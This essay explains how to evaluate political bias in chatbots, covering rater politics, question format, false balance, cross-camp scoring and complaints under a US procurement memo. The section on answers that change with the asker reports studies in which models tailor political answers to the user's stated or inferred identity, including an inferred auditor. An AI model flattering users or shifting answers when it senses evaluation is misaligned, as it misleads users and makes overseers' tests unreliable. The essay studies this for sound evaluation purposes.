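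- In *Poli-Bias* (2026), two master's students judged whether pairs of answers about international conflicts favoured one country. Their agreement with each other was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with Claude was about 0.25 lower, and with the Chinese model GLM-4.7 about 0.42 lower.

In the second study, Claude's agreement with the students was 0.69 on pairs drawn evenly from all models and tasks, not far below the students' agreement of 0.81 with each other. On pairs chosen because of disagreement, Claude's agreement with the students fell to 0.24, while the students' agreement with each other was still 0.67. A model judge may thus be adequate for routine answers but poor at judging the ones people argue about, which matter most in a test of bias. Neither study used a cross-section of the public, so neither can show how far model judges differ from ordinary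 voters.

In May 2025 Hall suggested that companies combine the two methods by surveying small groups of users from time to time and training models to predict their judgements. The larger the slant, the fewer ratings the survey needs. With a typical spread of verdicts, about 130 independent ratings give an 80% chance of detecting an average slant of 0.17, while a slant of 0.05 takes about 1,500. The evaluator should test the trained model on topics it hasn't seen and separately report its agreement with people on disputed answers.

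### Public opinion is not a definition of bias

A model judge that disagrees with the public isn't necessarily wrong, because people can see bias in a true statement or miss it in a misleading one. Hall's objection assumes that a good judge should reproduce what people perceive, but he acknowledged to Harrison that what users find neutral may not be factually correct, and that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant.

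Westwood, Grimmer and Hall defend using people's perceptions to measure slant on the grounds that most of their questions involve competing values that facts can't settle. This defense works well for the death penalty, where two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the state should execute murderers. It is weaker for tariffs, because whether to protect an industry at consumers' expense is a question of values, but who pays for a tariff is partly a question of evidence. If a chatbot reports that evidence accurately and half the public calls the answer slanted, a company that trained the chatbot to seem less slanted would make the answer worse.

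In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Hall uses this extreme case to argue that developers need to test models for factual accuracy as well as slant, and that a model's answers should make clear when the evidence is overwhelming.

Stray and colleagues expect that requiring approval from both sides would discourage misleading answers, because each side would object to the other's false arguments, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this yet. That benefit seems doubtful for facts that most people on both sides get wrong, and raters often miss errors even when politics isn't involved.

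Hall warns that a neutral answer may also reinforce the status quo, since treating change and no change as equally reasonable gives nobody a reason to act. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give very different results. The choice between definitions is partly political, so an evaluator should state which one a score uses. An evaluator should also check the factual claims in political answers before asking anyone which way the answers lean.

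## How raters' politics and the choice of questions bias the verdict

Two raters who accept the same definition of slant can still see opposite slants in the same answer. People on both sides of a dispute tend to think balanced coverage favours their opponents, a tendency psychologists call the hostile media effect.

### Raters who see bias against their own side

Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. Sixty-eight students were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral views.

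| Judgement of the same programmes | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

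Vallone and colleagues found two causes. The camps disagreed about what was in the programmes, as their estimates of favourable references show, and they applied different standards. Someone who thinks the truth is almost entirely on one side will consider an even split unfair to that side. Even after the researchers adjusted for what each student thought the programmes contained, the camps differed sharply over how biased the programmes were.

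In both camps, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. Well-informed raters are better at catching a wrong drug dose, but using them to judge political answers may make this problem worse. The students who said they knew more also cared more about the conflict, so the study can't fully separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of caring.

The effect is weaker when people don't care much. After the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues had supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan rate articles about the campaign, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those raters still had strong feelings about either candidate. A later meta-analysis of 34 studies found a moderate effect overall, and a larger one among people more involved in the topic. Chatbot raters should therefore disagree more about answers on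 abortion than about answers on zoning rules.

In the Stanford study of May 2025, both Republicans and Democrats saw most models as left-leaning. The hostile media effect can't explain this on its own, because it would lead Republicans to see a balanced answer as left-leaning and Democrats to see it as right-leaning. It could still explain part of the gap between the parties. Suppose an answer's average slant is −0.25 among Republicans and −0.05 among Democrats, where negative means towards Democrats. If each party's politics shift its ratings by the same amount in opposite directions, the slant without that influence is the midpoint, −0.15. An evenly split panel would average −0.15, but a panel with 70% Democrats would average −0.11 and one with 70% Republicans would average −0.19.

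The assumption of equal shifts has some support. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined many experiments on how people judge political information and found nearly the same average bias in liberals (a correlation of 0.235) and conservatives (0.255). But these are averages over many topics, and one party may care much more than the other about a particular question, so an evaluator should publish each party's ratings next to the midpoint.

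People may also fail to notice a slant they agree with. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research by Messer in which people saw an answer as objective when its bias matched their own politics. A partisan's report that an answer is neutral is therefore weaker evidence when the answer favours their side.

An evaluator can measure these tendencies with two mirror-image answers. One gives three arguments for the left-wing position and one for the right-wing position, and the other does the reverse, with arguments of similar quality. A group with no tilt would give the two answers ratings of equal size and opposite sign, which average to zero. If Republicans rate the first answer −0.6 and the second +0.2, the average of −0.2 estimates how far their own views shift their ratings on that topic.

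### What people have heard about the chatbot

In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed one of their economic beliefs with ChatGPT. Most academic economists reject these beliefs, which included that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT was instructed to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

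Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of material from the other party's side and that this might skew its answers. Another quarter read the same warning along with facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had donated to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump. The facts and photographs were genuine. A third group read that AI systems can be biased, without being told in which direction, and a fourth read nothing.

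Both partisan warnings made people more likely to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Among people who read nothing, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think so, but among those who read the warnings, the difference between the parties was not significant.

The warnings also made ChatGPT less persuasive. Among people who read no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, 28% less than with no warning. The share of people who abandoned the belief dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning about bias had no detectable effect, so people seem to have reacted to the suggestion that ChatGPT was on the other side, not just to a reminder that AI makes mistakes. People who read the longer warning also wrote more and argued more, which fits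 the idea that they were defending their side.

DiGiuseppe and Robison asked about ChatGPT's bias in general, not the slant of a particular answer, so their experiment doesn't show how much a company's name would change the slant raters see. But it is a good reason to hide the names, as the Stanford researchers did. To measure the effect directly, an evaluator can show the same answer to some raters without a label and to others with a company's name. With a typical spread of verdicts, detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 750 ratings of each version.

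A company can't hide its chatbot's name from its own users, so complaints may rise after a prominent politician calls the chatbot biased, even if its answers haven't changed.

### Chatbots that share the user's politics

Users of the social network X can ask chatbots such as Grok and Perplexity to check a claim, and preliminary research suggests that Republicans tend to choose Grok. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested whether a fact-checking chatbot's political slant affects how much people learn from it. They built two versions of a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and wrote from a left-leaning perspective, and the other did the same for the right. Both had to cite a fact-checking organisation where possible.

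The researchers ran two experiments with 705 Americans in all. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot and then rated the headline again. In the first experiment, everyone used both chatbots, each for four headlines. In the second, each participant chose one.

| Headline and the chatbot's verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Average change in trust, second experiment |
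|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics mattered much less than its verdict. In the first experiment, participants' trust in a true headline rose less when the headline was unwelcome to their side and the chatbot seemed politically distant from them. For false headlines, the chatbot's perceived politics made no detectable difference.

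This result seems to conflict with the 28% loss of persuasion after a warning, possibly because the participants had different information. He and colleagues gave people a list of the news outlets each chatbot used, while DiGiuseppe and Robison told people outright that the chatbot might be biased against them. People may also defend a belief about rent control more stubbornly than their first impression of a headline.

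The wrong verdicts are more worrying for anyone who collects ratings. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. If raters discuss a political claim with the chatbot before an evaluator asks them whether it is accurate, many will repeat what the chatbot told them.

People also chose chatbots that matched their politics. In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. This can make in-product ratings misleading. Suppose a right-leaning chatbot satisfies 80% of conservatives and 40% of liberals, while a balanced one satisfies 70% of both. If nine in ten users of the right-leaning chatbot are conservative, its approval is 76%, above the balanced chatbot's 70%. If equal numbers of liberals and conservatives each judged both chatbots,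 the right-leaning one's approval would be only 60%.

### Which questions, and in what format

Even a perfectly balanced panel judges only the answers it is shown, so the choice of questions affects the result. Suppose a model's average slant is −0.3 on social issues and +0.1 on economic ones. A test with 20 social questions and 10 economic ones gives an overall slant of −0.17, while a test with 10 social questions and 20 economic ones gives −0.03. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models at the two extremes of the May 2025 study.

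Researchers have no agreed list of political issues from which to draw a fair sample. *IssueBench* (2025), a large set of prompts for testing how models write about political issues, compares models' positions with those of Democratic and Republican voters on 20 issues, and acknowledges that these may not represent American politics as a whole. It also distinguishes leaning one way on an issue from favouring a party. A model may favour same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, rather than because Democrats favour it.

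An average can also hide strong positions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a voter can count as moderate by having no opinions, mostly moderate ones, or strong left-wing and right-wing ones that balance out. A chatbot's average slant can be zero for the same three reasons, so an evaluator should publish the slant on each question.

The format of the answers can matter more than the topics. The Washington Post's June 2026 test limited answers to 30 words and told models to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person and not give "the essay" a title. One critic had already objected to treating scepticism about tariffs as left-wing. The same critic then repeated the test on two models, removing these conditions in stages.

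| Conditions | GPT-5.5 answers with only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8 answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| The critic's repeat with the Post's instructions | About the same | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The critic used AI models to score the answers, but the models' scores matched the Post's labels in 178 of 180 cases, so the scoring doesn't explain the change. Most of the change came from the format. Further tests suggested that the word "essay" may have led to one-sided answers, although those differences were within the margin of error.

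The Post's 30-word limit is defensible. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always gave both sides within it, so 30 words are enough to mention two positions. A strict limit also shows which arguments a model keeps when it has to leave something out, which matters for products that give very short answers. But few ChatGPT users ask for 30-word answers, so the Post's 80% is a poor estimate of what they normally see.

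The dispute over fringe questions is about what counts as the right-wing position. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Decoder reports that Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy. The critic argues that most Republicans would reject conquest too, so a model's rejecting it doesn't show left-wing bias. The critic therefore kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the answer labelled left-wing and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the one labelled right-wing.

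This rule is sensible, but the critic applied it to a test whose results were already public. An evaluator using it should set the threshold before seeing any answers. The rule also makes neutrality depend on current party opinion, so a question could enter or leave the test because voters changed their minds.

The critic still found bias in GPT-5.5 when using a stricter scoring method that counted any preference for one side. By that measure, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least somewhat left, compared with 30% of Claude's. Many of GPT-5.5's answers presented both sides but still favoured one. GPT-5.5's bias figure can therefore be 16%, 73% or 80%, depending on the instructions, the questions and whether bias means leaving out a side or preferring one.

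An evaluator can reduce this dependence by drawing questions from those users ask, keeping the chatbot's normal settings, and repeating the test with a short format if the product uses one. Scoring many random halves of the question list will show how much the result depends on which questions were included.

### Answers that change with the asker

Chatbots often adapt their answers to what they can infer about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from political surveys and changed only what the asker said about themselves. On 500 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, they measured whether each model answered more like Democratic or Republican survey respondents.

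| What the asker said | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

Models gave nearly the same answers to an asker who claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI as to one who gave no identity. When Törnberg and Schimmel had models describe the likely asker of a question that gave no identity, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also predicted that this asker wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that political tests partly measure how a model adapts to the person it infers is testing it.

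The models clearly changed their answers, but it is less clear why. A model that treats the Democratic answer as correct might predict that a researcher wants it for that reason alone. Some models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models that started furthest left moved the most to the right, and take this as a sign of accommodation. But there were only six models, and the same pattern would appear if they all ended up at a similar conservative position, because those that started further left would have moved further.

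Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, seem to have found the opposite. They ran nearly 150,000 conversations that varied the user's politics, expertise, style of argument and position. Models were more receptive to left-leaning users, even when left-leaning and right-leaning users defended the same position. Training on different political texts could largely remove or reverse the difference.

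The two results are compatible. Törnberg and Schimmel's models shifted their answers further for conservative askers because they started on the left, but their answers still agreed with progressive askers more often. Progressive askers got answers closer to their own party on 85% to 93% of questions, compared with 57% to 86% for conservative askers.

This adaptation is a problem for any evaluation in which raters write their own prompts. A Republican who asks why the government lets so many people cross the border and a Democrat who asks why it treats migrants so harshly may each get an answer they find fair. Their ratings would make the chatbot look neutral, even though it told them different things. An evaluator can detect this by having both groups rate both answers. The table shows invented slant ratings, in which negative numbers mean a slant towards Democrats.

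| | Democrats' rating | Republicans' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the Democrat received | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Answer the Republican received | +0.5 | +0.1 |

If people rate only the answers they received, their ratings average zero. When everyone rates both answers, the one given to the Democrat averages −0.3 and the one given to the Republican +0.3, so the chatbot's slant differs by 0.6 depending on the asker's party. The same table shows the raters' own tilt, with Democrats averaging +0.2 across the two answers and Republicans −0.2, as the hostile media effect predicts.

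Whether a chatbot should adapt this much is a separate question. Explaining a policy in terms a conservative cares about may help that user understand it, but giving conservatives and progressives different facts would be much harder to defend.

### When the accurate answer looks slanted

Suppose a user asks whether tax cuts pay for themselves and gets two answers. The first is that they generally don't, because the extra growth recovers only part of the lost revenue. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe this as the consensus among academic economists. The second answer is only that some economists think tax cuts pay for themselves and others disagree. This makes a minority view look like one side of an even split among experts, which journalists call false balance.

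A hypothetical panel has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and it scores a left-wing slant as −1, no slant as 0 and a right-wing slant as +1. In the accurate answer, 60% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats see a left-wing slant and everyone else sees none, so the average is −0.35. In the falsely balanced answer, 10% of Republicans see a left-wing slant and 10% of Democrats see a right-wing one, so the average is zero. The bias could run the other way on rent control, since many Democrats may see an accurate account of its effect on housing supply as right-wing.

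An evaluator can split the question about rent control into a factual part (how rent control affects the housing supply) and a value part (whether protecting current tenants is worth that effect). Experts can then check the factual part, while the panel judges slant only on the value part.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall defend their topics as mainly about values, and they point out that Democrats and independents also saw slant, not only Republicans. This counts against the idea that Republicans were simply rejecting unwelcome facts. It isn't conclusive, because Democrats may also label a true statement left-leaning if they mostly hear it from their own politicians. The Decoder makes the related point that some positions labelled right-wing in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

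An evaluator can estimate the size of this problem by mixing in factual control questions, which have well-established answers, half of them welcome to each party. He and colleagues used a good method for choosing such items. They had 356 people rate how good each of 200 headlines would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true, dropped the 43 that favoured neither, and drew equal numbers of true and false headlines that favoured each side. If a panel gives an average rating of −0.3 to accurate, plainly worded answers to control questions whose answers favour the left, a similar rating for a disputed answer is weak evidence that the chatbot did anything wrong.

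### Scoring answers by agreement across camps

A simple average of approval favours whichever camp has more raters. Suppose that 80% of raters are on the left and 20% are on the right. A partisan answer pleases 90% of the left and 40% of the right, while a balanced answer pleases 70% of each. The partisan answer wins, with 80% approval overall to the balanced answer's 70%.

Community Notes, the system that lets users of X attach corrections and context to posts, uses a formula that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Users rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The core of the algorithm predicts each rating as

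rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The algorithm estimates all these numbers together from raters' past ratings, without using data on their politics. It places raters near one another if they tend to like the same notes. If a note's support comes mostly from one camp, the last term accounts for that support, so the note's helpfulness stays low. The system displays a note as helpful only if its helpfulness passes a threshold, which normally requires support from both camps.

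For the two chatbot answers, left-wing raters have position +1 and right-wing raters −1, and the first three terms are combined into one number for general approval. The partisan answer, with 90% approval from left-wing raters and 40% from right-wing raters, has a general approval of 65% and a position of 25 points towards the left. The balanced answer has a general approval of 70% and a position of zero, so it now wins.

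An evaluator who knows the raters' politics can get the same result without the algorithm by giving each camp half the weight. The algorithm is more useful for an open site that has no information about its visitors, but it needs many people to rate the same items. To use it, Arena would first have to show many visitors the same political answers.

The division the algorithm finds may also not be political. If raters disagree most about how long answers should be, the two camps will be people who like detail and people who don't. A lopsided crowd can also shift the midpoint between the camps, which changes how much of a note's support counts as general helpfulness. The predictions alone don't determine where the midpoint belongs, so the algorithm has to make additional assumptions, and in a mostly left-wing crowd the midpoint can end up closer to the left.

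Raters from both camps can agree on something false, and an accurate answer that one side rejects, such as the one about tax cuts, will score badly. Organised raters can also behave like members of the other camp for a while, then use that position to support a partisan answer. The method works best for questions about values, after someone else has checked the facts.

### Complaints under the US procurement memo

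*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memo M-26-04) tells US federal agencies how to buy AI that complies with the July 2025 order against "woke" AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it on 11 December 2025, and it expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. The first of its two principles, "truth-seeking", says language models must be truthful, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", says they must be nonpartisan, and that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

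When an agency buys a language model, it must ask the vendor for a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough. By 11 March 2026, agencies also had to set up their own process for their users to report these answers. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The contract should allow termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

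Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that complaints go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest and decides whether to change anything. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wants a public reporting system. Agencies have their own reporting processes, which partly address this objection, but OMB doesn't require agencies or vendors to publish the complaints. Hickok also criticises OMB for relying on vendors' tests of their own models without requiring independent evaluation.

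A single complaint can be valuable if it includes the whole conversation, the date and the model's version, because an investigator can then check the facts, repeat the prompt and see whether the fault recurs. Several similar complaints soon after an update are a good reason to test that topic. The number of violations that reviewers confirm is the minimum number that occurred.

The number of complaints can't show how often a chatbot is biased or in which direction, because not every user who sees a fault reports it. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 political answers, of which 1,000 lean left and 1,000 lean right. If 20% of the users who get a left-leaning answer complain, but only 2% of those who get a right-leaning one do, there will be 200 complaints of left-wing bias and 20 of right-wing bias. The complaints would suggest a strong left-wing slant, although the chatbot has no overall slant.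 The reporting rates could differ this much because of the chatbot's reputation, the hostile media effect, or the politics of the agency's staff.

Complaint counts are also a poor way to compare vendors, since one model may have more users, answer more political questions or have an easier-to-find complaint button. The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, and a complaint alone cannot establish that intent. An agency would need evidence such as training instructions or the hidden instructions the model receives with each prompt, and OMB lets agencies request information about these.

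The two principles can also conflict over a single complaint. An employee might report the accurate answer about tax cuts as partisan, and a vendor that softened the answer to satisfy that employee could breach the truth-seeking principle. Agencies should therefore have someone check the facts before they record a complaint as a violation of neutrality.

To estimate how often violations happen, an agency has to examine answers that nobody complained about, because a lack of complaints doesn't show how rare violations are. If reviewers from both parties and a fact-checker read 1,000 randomly chosen political answers and correctly find no violations, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%.
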